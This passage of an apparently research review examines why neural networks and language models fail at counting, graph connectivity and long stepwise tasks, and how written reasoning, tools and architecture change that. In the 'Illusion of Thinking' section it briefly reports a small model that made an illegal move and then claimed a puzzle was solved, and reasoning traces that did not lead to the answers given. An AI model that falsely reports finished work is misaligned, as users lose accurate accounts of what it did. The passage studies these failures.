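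The team also checked whether the probes were reading length instead of count, which Venkatesh's study left uncertain. They mixed the target item with others so that length and count differed, and the probes could read each separately. In three of the six models, a probe gave the exact count more often than the model did.

Language models use internal counts in other tasks too. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies a small group of components that tracks a target length across several tasks. The components' geometry resembles one that researchers had earlier found in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it breaks text into lines.

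### Longer lists and other tasks

On longer lists, the count itself becomes unreliable. Dai and Fan measured how far each model could count before most of its answers were wrong. Beyond that length, no layer they examined contained the exact count. A probe on an early layer gave readings that still rose with list length, but much more slowly than the true count. At the last layer, the readings fell as the lists grew. A better readout therefore could not recover the exact count, because the earlier layers no longer hold it.

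The probes do not generalize to longer lists either. Ait Hou and colleagues trained one on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about 10 for every length and was never right. But a probe trained on all lengths except one was more than 70% accurate when the missing length was 11, 12, 13 or 14. The model therefore stores these counts in an orderly way, but not along a single straight line that continues indefinitely.

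Garcia's nine-row repair has a similar limit within single digits. On passage counting, it was right for 92.3% of passages with a count of 1 but only 30.6% of those with a count of 7. For counts from 10 to 20, Garcia wrote the probe's estimate into the output and got every answer right. This shows that the count was readable, but the answers came from the probe rather than the model.

The repair also depends on the format of the prompt. Rows trained on natural passages scored 18.0% on artificial ones, slightly below the unmodified model's 20.7%. On school mathematics problems that take several steps, probes found almost no trace of the answer before the model started writing, so a better readout would have had little to recover. For short lists, asking a model to write out the items before it counts them is more dependable.

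Dai and Fan extended the view to a task that requires tracking objects' locations through a series of swaps instead of counting. They transplanted internal values from a different series of swaps into Gemma 4 26B. The locations it reported matched the transplanted series in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a control edit. This supports the idea that the model carries forward a hidden state, but the effect is modest and the result comes from one model.

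### Connectivity and Go

None of these counting studies tested graph connectivity or Go. The third view may not apply to connectivity. In Ye and colleagues' simplified transformers, the part that follows paths gives a score of zero to both unconnected nodes and connected nodes beyond its reach, so the readout cannot recover the correct answer from it.

KataGo's internal values change when a ring closes, but this doesn't show that they encode whether the opponent can capture the ring. To support the third view in Go, researchers would have to recover the ring's true safety from those values in positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly, then show that changing this signal changes KataGo's evaluation. The comparison by Wang and colleagues found a response to rings but tested neither point.

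## Fourth view: working in steps or with tools removes the limit

The fourth view is that algorithmic blind spots come from answering immediately, so they matter little in a system that can take as many steps as a task needs. Limited depth, learned shortcuts and a faulty readout are all problems within a single forward pass. But a language model ordinarily runs one forward pass for every token it writes, and each pass can draw on everything written so far. Many systems can also write and run programs.

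### What written steps add

To find the parity of 11000, a model can write down the running bit that the usual program keeps. Each new bit depends only on the previous bit and the next digit, so no forward pass has to combine all five digits. A string of 1,000 digits takes 1,000 steps of the same kind.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes the gain in terms of serial computation, in which steps must happen one after another. A transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can do about T such steps, even if it has few layers.

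*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of steps it writes.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L |
| Proportional to n | Every automaton, including the one for parity |
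| Proportional to n² | Connectivity, even when each edge has a direction |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems a program can solve in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. It includes connectivity, cycle detection and counting. Letting a network work through a logarithmic number of steps adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem that those steps would help it solve.

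Their proof shows that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols along a tape. The tokens serve as the machine's memory, so the transformer has to find what it last wrote in a given cell. It can work out the current cell x by adding up the machine's moves, but attention produces averages, so after i tokens it has x/i instead of x. Two visits to cell 3, at tokens 6 and 12, give 3/6 and 3/12, which don't match.

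Layer normalisation solves this problem. The transformer forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), and layer normalisation rescales it to a standard length, which removes i. Both visits then give the same vector, in the direction (3, 1, −3, −1), so attention can match them.

The proof uses idealised attention and a slightly modified form of layer normalisation, and it doesn't cover training. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a polynomial number of forward passes through a large model would probably be impractical. They also fix the number of steps in advance. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if it is allowed to keep writing until it produces a special token that ends the computation. A real system also needs a way to determine when to stop.

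### A graph search in writing

Suppose a prompt lists the edges A–C, C–E, E–B, B–A and D–F, and asks whether a path joins A to F. Breadth-first search is a standard way to find out. It keeps a list of marked nodes and a queue of nodes to check next, starting with A marked and in the queue. A model can carry out the search by writing one line for each node it checks.

| Node checked | Its neighbours | Newly marked | Queue afterwards |
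|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, B | C, B | C, B |
| C | A, E | E | B, E |
| B | E, A | none | E |
| E | C, B | none | empty |

The queue is now empty and F is unmarked, so no path joins A to F. The third line also shows a cycle. The search reached B from A, but B's other neighbour, E, is already marked, so the edge B–E completes the cycle.

For each line, the model has to find one node's edges in the prompt and check its own list of marked nodes. Attention is well suited to both lookups, and neither needs more layers as the graph grows. Wu suspects that KataGo's network lacks this kind of record.

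The theorem allows n² steps because its Turing machine has to move along the tape to reach a distant entry. Attention can read that entry directly, so a search written out step by step can take far fewer steps.

### Letting a program do the counting

A model that can use a program doesn't have to carry out the steps itself. The instruction `len(items)` returns the length of a Python list, whether it has 11 items or 11 million. The model only has to recognise that the question requires counting, write the instruction and report the result. Language models are good at recognising what a question requires, and their training data contains many examples of such instructions. Similarly, a short search program can check connectivity in graphs far too large for a model to trace in text.

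If this is right, a model's errors in a single forward pass matter about as much as a person's errors in mental arithmetic when a calculator is available. Developers already give models such tools. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a prompt that lets the model run Python up to 20 times while it reasons. Its instructions are to call Python early and "let the code do the heavy lifting".

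### Counting hundreds of identical letters

Dai and Fan tested how much written reasoning helps when a model has no program to run. They gave models sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many letters each contained. They tested each length once, starting at 1, and accepted only the exact number.

A model's counting capacity is the length at which it stops giving the exact answer more often than not. To estimate it, Dai and Fan tried every possible cut k in the record of right and wrong answers, and chose the one with the highest value of

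fit(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

Here n is the number of lengths tested, c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of exact answers before and after the cut, and p₁ and p₂ are the corresponding proportions. They required p₁ to be above one half and p₂ below it. Unlike Sato's zero-error horizon, this measure does not end at the first error, which matters because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model gave at least one exact answer beyond the length of its first error.

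The study tested 205 models, some both with and without reasoning. The median capacity was 50 letters. One small Llama model reached only 2, while Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on reached the highest value, 627. Each test ended when the model lost count, unless the token limit or a technical fault stopped it.

Accuracy fell abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% as the length increased by about one-tenth of the model's capacity. In repeated tests of Claude Fable 5, the drop came between 313 and 345 letters. Many of the wrong answers also followed a pattern. For example, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past its limit were exactly 100 too low.

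The choice of symbol and separator can change a model's capacity severalfold. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Llama 4 Maverick managed 55 items when each was "a" and 5 when each was "aa". But across 16 models and 11 such encodings, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity, and the encoding for 6%. In a group of six open models with more similar capacities, the shares were 39% and 30%.

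The most direct test of the fourth view used 77 hybrid models, whose users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Reasoning multiplied the number of tokens written by a median of 224, but the median change in capacity was zero. Half of the models had changes between a loss of 3 letters and a gain of 7. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

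### What the models could write

In these tests, the models could not use tools and were told to reply with only a single number. With reasoning on, they could first write up to 8,192 tokens of intermediate steps. The tests show that written reasoning often fails to improve counting, but they didn't cover models that can run a program.

The token limit also hid some gains. With reasoning on, 16 of the 77 models ran out of tokens before wrong answers could show how far they could count. Dai and Fan retested these models with four times as many tokens. DeepSeek V3.2, which could count 12 letters without reasoning, then reached at least 80. But the median change from using reasoning, across all 77 models, rose only from zero to one letter, and ten of the 16 retested models still had no firm value for their counting capacity.

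Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning traces from failed counts. In 434, the visible steps did not lead to the answer, although some companies show only a summary of the reasoning. In 247, the model counted something it had written instead of the letters in the prompt. One model counted to 1,000 and then wrote, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000."

Written steps are hard to use when the letters are identical. If a model writes "47", nothing in the text shows which letter is the 47th, so the model can lose its place. Theory doesn't rule out success, because position numbers distinguish the letters inside the network and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction can keep a counter. But the trained models do not keep track reliably.

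They do much better when every step refers to something they can find again. Dai and Fan gave three models other long tasks, with up to 320 steps. In the first, each word pointed to another word, and the model had to follow the chain to its end. In the others, it had to add up a series of changes to a number or follow an automaton with four states.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
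|---|---|---|---|
| Counting identical letters | 89 | 115 | 352 |
| Following a chain of words | 299 | at least 320 | at least 320 |
| Keeping a running total | at least 320 | at least 320 | 276 |
| Following an automaton | at least 320 | at least 320 | at least 320 |

These capacities don't imply perfect accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, answered 88% of the automaton questions correctly. But following a chain is a simple form of path-finding, so these results support the fourth view for graph tasks more than the counting results do. Reasoning also raised the capacity to track objects through a series of swaps in 12 of 13 hybrid models, by a median factor of 4.6, while their counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07.

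### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument over written steps began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, taking people across a river in a small boat, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

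On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, and reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8. Near that point they also wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although most were well below the 64,000-token limit. Giving them the correct algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

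Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. Lawsen wrote the reply largely with Claude Opus and meant it as satire, according to a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025). Some of its criticisms were still sound. Apple's team had marked the models wrong for failing to solve the river puzzle with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, which is impossible. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

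The argument about output length was weaker. In the first draft, Lawsen greatly overestimated how many tokens a solution needs. In the revised version, Lawsen put the output limit at about 12 disks and acknowledged that most models failed before 9. Shojaee and colleagues added that the first wrong move usually came early, after about 40 of the 255 moves for 8 disks. They dropped the impossible river puzzles and pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

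Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000 tokens. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave correct programs in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so tool use would not test reasoning. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure unaided reasoning, but a user who needs the right list of moves can run the program.

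The collapse may be explained by small errors that accumulate over many moves. If a model makes each move correctly 99.5% of the time, it has a 53% chance of completing 127 moves without an error, but only a 0.6% chance of completing 1,023. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with scrambled disk labels, so that they could not rely on a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

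Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still failed at 8 disks when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. That rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a network can make occasional mistakes without random sampling. Such mistakes do not suggest that models lack the algorithm, but they make long written solutions unreliable unless something checks each step. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small Qwen model attempted a 7-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves. It made an illegal move at step 23, continued for another 40 moves and then wrote that the puzzle was solved.

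Later studies still find a limit, but newer models can go further. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the tests to nine puzzles and again found sharp collapses. Dai and Fan's three models from 2026, however, could follow chains of about 300 links or more. 300 dependent steps are well beyond the point where the 2025 models usually made their first mistake in the Tower of Hanoi, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

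### Noticing the need for steps, and reading the input

The fourth view holds only if the system detects that a question needs steps, and if those steps start from a correct copy of the input. DeepSeek's prompt largely meets the first condition by telling the model to use Python. Without such an instruction, a model may immediately answer a question about a short string such as 11000 because the question looks easy. The reasoning models in Apple's tests also tended to write less just as the puzzles became too hard for them.

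A question can also look like a familiar one but need a different method. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested three models on 149 puzzles of this kind. Reasoning raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 30% to 60%, but the other two models gained only 10 and 8 percentage points. One of them solved 37 puzzles only with reasoning and 25 only without it. Boman notes that a model may write wrong steps or ignore its steps when it produces the answer.

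The second condition is harder to meet than it seems, because a program counts only what the model passes to it. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence of identical letters into a tool call, without counting them. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 letters accurately, but left out 50 to 200 letters from longer sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 accurately, but added as many as 475 extra letters to longer sequences. Even a correct counting program would return the wrong number for these faulty copies. Giving the program direct access to the original text avoids the problem, because the model doesn't have to reproduce it.

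Running code works for text and lists of edges, which a program can read exactly. Pictures still need interpretation, and running code did not help the agents that miscounted loops of rope. Extra steps have a similar weakness in Go, where KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits because its search relied on the network that misjudges rings.

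## Do the failures shrink in larger and newer models?

Written steps and programs get around a network's weaknesses. The weaknesses might also fade as companies build larger models, but the four explanations lead to different predictions about this.

If fixed depth causes the failures, extra layers should help a lot and extra width very little, because each new layer can double or triple the network's reach along a path. The failures would still occur, but on longer paths. If the cause is a shortcut, a larger network trained on the same examples will probably learn the same shortcut, and only different examples would change that. If the network stores the count but its digit outputs don't read it, there is no clear reason to expect improvement with size, since a wider network also has more directions in which to store a count that those outputs miss. If the cause is having to answer in a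 single forward pass, size should matter less than whether the model writes out steps or runs code.

Controlled experiments test these predictions best because researchers can train networks that differ only in size, although these networks are tiny. Comparisons of commercial models cover the systems people use, but these models may differ in training data, design and reasoning as well as size. If a newer model scores better, researchers can't tell from the comparison which difference caused the improvement.

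### Learning a graph one pair at a time

In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained each network on a single graph whose edges have directions, so a path from A to B doesn't imply a path back. The network never receives the list of edges, only examples made up of two node names and a label, Y if a path leads from the first node to the second and N if not. A language model faces a similar task when it reads in one document that A causes B and in another that B causes C, and is later asked whether A causes C.

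Some of the graphs were grids. To build a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, Roy and Saparov wrote each node's number as two digits and drew an edge wherever one digit goes up by one. Node 37, for example, has edges to 47 and 38. A path leads from node u to node v exactly when

v − u has no negative entry

where u and v stand for the nodes' lists of digits. From 37 to 59 the difference is (2, 2), so there is a path. From 37 to 64 it is (3, −3), and there is none, because no edge lowers a digit. A network that learns two suitable numbers for each node only has to compare them.

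The other graphs consisted of separate chains, such as ten chains of ten nodes. All the networks had four layers. Roy and Saparov varied the width by giving each node a vector of 32 to 1,024 numbers, and trained ten networks for each setting. The table gives the results on pairs outside the training set.

| What increased | Two-dimensional grid | Ten separate chains |
|---|---|---|
| Width (100 nodes) | Accuracy approached 100% | Accuracy did not improve, and the loss rose |
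| Computation spent on training (100 nodes) | The loss became low | The loss kept rising |
| Number of nodes (50 to 800) | Accuracy stayed close to 100% | About 60% for 50 nodes, 80% for 100 and close to 100% from 200 |

On the chains, the networks became almost perfect on their training pairs while their loss on new pairs rose. They were memorising answers, and extra width and longer training only made that easier.

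Extra nodes helped because they supply more data. One chain of 100 nodes contains 4,950 connected pairs, compared with 950 in five chains of 20, 450 in ten chains of 10, and 200 in twenty chains of 5. Accuracy was close to 100% with one or five chains and fell with ten or more. Increasing the width from 256 to 1,024 did not fix the drop, but quadrupling the number of nodes raised accuracy sharply.

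Grids of higher dimension showed the same pattern. With 100 nodes, accuracy was highest in one dimension and much lower in five, where the grid is at most three nodes wide in any direction. Here too, going from 100 to 400 nodes helped far more than widening the model.

Roy and Saparov explain the difference geometrically, arguing that the nodes of a grid have simple coordinates that reveal whether a path exists, while the nodes of separate chains do not. The claim about chains is true if each node gets only one number. In the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, either A or D must have the larger number, or they tie, and any of these would wrongly imply a path between them.

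But two numbers per node are enough. A, B and C can be (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and D, E and F can be (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3). Both numbers rise along each chain, while between chains one rises and the other falls, so the rule for grids gives the right answer for every pair. The same arrangement works for any number of chains. Separate chains therefore need no more numbers per node than a two-dimensional grid, and even the narrowest network was wide enough to hold them. Training failed to find these coordinates when connected pairs were scarce, which fits the second view better than any limit on what the network can represent.

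The experiment provides little evidence about depth, because every network had four layers and the input was only two tokens long. Ye and colleagues varied depth on graphs given in the input, but their networks still failed on two separate chains with extra layers.

### Searching a graph in the prompt

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of directed edges, a start node and a goal node, and had them name the next node on a path to the goal. The graphs had no cycles, and a path always existed.

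They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps one must follow the branches to know which one leads to the goal. If two branches leave the start and the wrong one ends after two steps, a lookahead of two is enough, however far away the goal is. Most random graphs have a lookahead of one or two, and larger values are exponentially rarer.

A six-layer network trained on 883 million random graphs did badly on graphs with a lookahead of five, although its training included some. The researchers then trained an identical network on the same number of graphs, but with every lookahead up to 20 equally common. It was nearly perfect on all the test graphs, including the random ones, so the improvement came from the choice of training examples.

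Saparov and colleagues also traced how the successful networks found their answers. Each node's vector holds the set of nodes it can reach, and each layer merges the sets of nodes that are already linked. A set can double in size with every layer, as in the theoretical constructions for connectivity. For almost all the inputs they examined, they could follow an unbroken series of these merges from the first layer to the answer. The networks did not always merge the largest sets available, which may be why one trained on lookaheads up to 12 could solve lookaheads of 13 and 14 but none longer.

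They then varied graph size and network size separately. For each graph size, they trained 14 networks with eight layers and a width of 16, each on 236 million examples. The share of networks that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) puts that share below 20% for graphs of more than 40 nodes.

The networks that failed were deep enough for the task. No path in a 40-node graph is longer than 39 edges, and eight rounds of doubling can cover more than that. Some networks of the same design learned the task from different random starting weights, so suitable weights existed, but training usually failed to reach them.

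Extra parameters did not make training more dependable. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks were quicker to reach a plateau where the loss temporarily stopped falling. But Saparov and colleagues found no relation between a network's size and how much training it needed to get past the plateau and solve the task.

The paper concludes that larger transformers will not learn to search reliably with standard training, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Small networks could already learn 31-node graphs on some runs, so the test doesn't show whether a large network would succeed on graphs where small ones nearly always fail. The paper acknowledges that much larger models might behave differently and that training on easy graphs first might help. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* reports the same decline on larger star-shaped graphs but attributes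 part of the difficulty to peculiarities of that task. It also notes that many unsuccessful networks still did better than guessing.

Saparov and colleagues repeated the test with written steps. In one version, the network had to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then goes back to try another. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, as the fourth view predicts, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total, because each example takes more computation in a larger network.

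In a second version, the network first picked a visited node and then one of its unvisited neighbours, and larger networks did no better than smaller ones. These small networks had to learn the search procedure from scratch, whereas commercial models are trained on text that includes many descriptions of it. The three commercial models that Dai and Fan tested followed long chains well, but those chains had no branches to choose between.

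The size experiments in both papers increased width, so neither contradicts the prediction that depth helps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), a theoretical follow-up on how training proceeds, attributes exponential power to depth. Together, the controlled experiments suggest that a larger model will avoid these failures only if its training data also changes or its training becomes more reliable.

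### One right answer and sixteen

Commercial models have improved on elementary tasks, but less than their usual scores suggest. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test made only of such tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran it on 18 models. The test's 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

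The paper compares two scores, the first of which is the share of individual answers that are correct. The five best models reached 96% to 98%. The second score is the share of families in which a model answers all four prompts correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in all. The same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on this measure, with an average of 85.8%. A model that gets 15 of the 16 answers right scores 94% for that family on the first measure but gets no credit for the family on the second.

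Suppose a model answers each prompt correctly with probability p and its errors are independent. Then

chance of completing a family = p¹⁶

In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, had a single-answer score of 97.8%. If its errors were independent, Astra would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families.

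The errors are concentrated, as one would expect from a blind spot, but they are milder. If all of Astra's errors fell within the 7.6% of families that it did not complete, its error rate there would be 2.2 ÷ 7.6, or about 29%, so it would still have been right about seven times in ten. By contrast, the Qwen model that favoured even numbers was almost always wrong about lists of eleven items in one set of tests. Most of the failures that the exam detects in the best models come from an ability that works unreliably rather than a rule that the model never learned.

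Frontier models also differ mostly in reliability from the smaller, faster models that companies sell alongside them. Kelly and colleagues highlight 12 models of both kinds from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On a lenient score, which requires only one success in four tries, all 12 scored between 98.5% and 100%. On the strict score, they ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

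Companies' flagship models did not always rank high. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest strict score of the top five, at 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. These models differ in too many ways for the ranking to show the effect of size alone.

A high strict score is also hard for people to achieve. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. If errors were independent, someone that accurate would complete only about 21% of the families, although people's errors probably cluster too.

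### Prompts that earlier models had failed

The exam can't show how often models fail on simple questions in general, because its creators looked for questions that cause failures. They tried each original question four times on each of five models from the first half of 2026, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Each question also had to be simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

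A question needs only one error in 20 answers to pass this filter. A question that all five models answered correctly 95% of the time would still have a 64% chance of passing. So the filter doesn't show that the earlier models usually failed these questions. But it does bias the exam against those five models, so comparing them with their successors would exaggerate the progress.

The selection of questions affects the scores themselves more than the gap between the lenient and strict scores. Easier questions would raise both scores, but a model would still have to be right 16 times in a row to complete a family.

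### Errors in pictures

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects make up 23%. More than half of the wrong answers therefore involve counting or spatial relations, though the spatial errors cover much more than connectivity.

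The exam has more image prompts (316) than text prompts (228), but that explains only part of the imbalance. If visual errors occur only on image prompts, wrong answers are about twice as common on image prompts as on text prompts.

Extra reasoning before the answer also reduces visual errors much less than errors with text and symbols. Written steps again can't be more accurate than the model's first reading of the input. The exam allowed no tools, so it didn't test whether a model could correct its errors by enlarging the picture or measuring it with code.

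Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) let models run code and inspect images without limit while answering 161 questions about scientific images. Each model answered every question three times. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, got all three answers right on 103 questions, or 64%. Many models solved a similar number of questions at least once, but the top scorers were more consistent.

Closer inspection did not reliably improve the results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The questions also require scientific interpretation, so the scores don't measure perception alone.

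## Does a different architecture help networks see what is connected in an image?

The mistakes on Humanity's First Exam are mainly visual, but the models tested differ in too many ways to show whether a better design would prevent them. Pathfinder, a picture version of the question Minsky and Papert asked about perceptrons, allows a cleaner comparison. If fixed depth is the obstacle, a network that can keep repeating a step should follow curves that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot. An ordinary network should succeed with different training if the problem lies there instead.

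### Two dots and many curves

In the Pathfinder task, a network has to decide whether two white dots lie on the same curve. Linsley, Kim and colleagues drew each curve as a row of short dashes on a black square of 150 by 150 pixels (*Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, 2018). Each image contains two long curves and many shorter ones as clutter, with 150 dashes in all. The dots mark both ends of one long curve when the answer is yes, and one end of each long curve when it is no.

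This layout removes the obvious shortcuts. The dashes follow the same patterns whether the answer is yes or no, so counting dashes or loose ends doesn't help. The two long curves start close together, because otherwise the dots would usually be farther apart when the answer is no. People find the task easy, although they take longer when the dots are farther apart along the curve.

The team made three sets of a million pictures each, with long curves of 6, 9 and 14 dashes. They trained each network on 900,000 pictures from one set, tested it on the remaining 100,000, and kept the best of five runs.

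The simplest convolutional networks had one main layer, with 36 filters of 10 by 10 pixels, 16 of 15 by 15, or 9 of 20 by 20. Each filter covered 25 input channels, so all three versions had 90,000 weights in that layer. Linsley and colleagues chose these numbers to match the size of their own recurrent network, the horizontal gated recurrent unit (hGRU), which applies the same weights at every step.

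| Network | Parameters, as a multiple of the hGRU's | Longest curves it learned |
|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer | About 1 | 6 dashes |
| Three convolutional layers | Up to 10 | 9 dashes, except with the smallest filters |
| Five convolutional layers, largest filters | Up to 10 | Almost solved 14 dashes, but learned slowly |
| Fully convolutional network | 200 | 14 dashes |
| U-Net | Over 350 | 14 dashes |
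| ResNet with 152 layers | Nearly 1,000 | 14 dashes |
| hGRU, one layer run for eight steps | 1 | 14 dashes |

The last four networks in the table came close to perfect accuracy on all three sets. The one-layer convolutional networks did no better than guessing on 9 or 14 dashes. ResNets are convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its result to its input. The versions with 18 and 50 layers did not solve the task, although they went through the training pictures twice as many times as the smaller networks. The fully convolutional network and the U-Net are designed to label every pixel of a picture, and they combine fine detail with a coarse view of the whole.

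Direct links between distant points did not help much. Linsley and colleagues added an operation to some of the small networks that, like attention, lets all the points in a layer exchange information at once, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

### How a label spreads along a curve

The simple program that decides connectivity in a graph by marking neighbours also works on Pathfinder. It labels the dash at one dot, then every dash that continues a labelled one. If the label spreads one dash per step, a curve of 14 dashes takes 13 steps.

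The hGRU learns its own version of this rule. Each point of the picture holds a set of values, and at every step the network updates them using a window of 15 by 15 pixels. The excitatory part of the update strengthens a point's values, and the inhibitory part weakens them. After training, dashes that lined up strengthened each other, while dashes at right angles weakened each other. This helps activity spread along a curve without spreading into the clutter. The network applies the window twice per step, so an effect can travel up to 14 pixels in one step and 112 in eight.

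The network needed more steps for longer curves. It took four steps for curves of 6 dashes, six for 9 and eight for 14, or roughly one and a half dashes per step, as would be expected if a signal travelled along the curve at a steady speed. DeLiang Wang's oscillators also spread a signal through each connected piece, but he designed their links by hand, whereas the hGRU learned its rule from pictures with yes-or-no answers.

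These results fit the training explanation at least as well as the view that fixed depth is the obstacle. An hGRU that always runs for eight steps is equivalent to a fixed stack of layers with shared weights. Fifty layers are enough to carry information across a picture of this size, yet the 50-layer ResNet failed. As David Wu pointed out about KataGo, an ordinary convolutional network has to learn separately in each layer how to pass the signal on. A recurrent network learns this once, and every step of every training example helps improve the same weights.

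It is also unclear how general the learned rule is. Linsley and colleagues trained a new network for each path length, so they did not test whether an hGRU trained on 6-dash paths could follow 14-dash paths if it ran for more steps. Success on that test would be much better evidence that the network had learned a correct algorithm.

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, further trained ordinary convolutional networks, which have no recurrence, to detect contours. The networks learned to link separate line fragments into a contour in much the way people do. This task is easier than Pathfinder because a network can detect a contour without knowing which of two contours passes through a particular dot. But the result weakens the claim that linking fragments requires a network with feedback.

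### Path-X, a picture in a single row

The Long Range Arena, a set of tests for networks that read long sequences, includes a harder version of Pathfinder called Path-X. The network receives a picture of 128 by 128 pixels row by row, as a single sequence of 16,384 numbers. Vertically adjacent pixels are 128 places apart in the sequence, and nothing marks where each row ends, so the network has to learn the picture's layout as well as follow the curve. In 2021, transformers trained on Path-X did no better than guessing.

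Later that year, a state-space model called S4 solved it. A state-space model reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary, the state, which it updates with fixed matrices A, B and C:

state(k) = A · state(k − 1) + B · input(k)

output(k) = C · state(k)

A determines how long the state retains earlier inputs. If the state were a single number and A were 0.5, an input's contribution would shrink to about a thousandth after ten places, long before the pixel below arrived. With A = 0.999, 88% would remain after 128 places. S4 starts training with a matrix A chosen so that the state retains information over thousands of places.

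The update only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds, so an input that arrived j places earlier contributes C · Aʲ · B times its value to the current output. A computer can therefore calculate all the outputs in a layer together, without waiting for each state in turn. This makes training on long sequences practical, which it rarely is for ordinary recurrent networks. The fixed update also means that S4, unlike the hGRU, which follows the curve, processes the picture in the same order wherever the curve goes and combines the results over several layers.

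*Never Train from Scratch* (Amos et al., 2023) found that ordinary transformers roughly match S4 on the Long Range Arena, including Path-X, if they are first pretrained to fill in missing parts of the sequence. This pretraining used only the task's own data. For about two years before that, results on Path-X had been a standard argument for replacing transformers on long inputs. In those earlier results, both transformers and state-space models had started from random weights and learned only from yes-or-no answers.

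Pretraining gives the network much more to learn from. A Path-X label provides only one bit for an image of 16,384 pixels, so a network that cannot yet follow curves gets almost no information about how to improve. In pretraining, the network fills in missing pixels, which is easier if it knows that the pixel 128 places earlier is directly above and that a dash usually continues in the same direction. A transformer that has learned these regularities has a much better starting point for learning which dots are connected.

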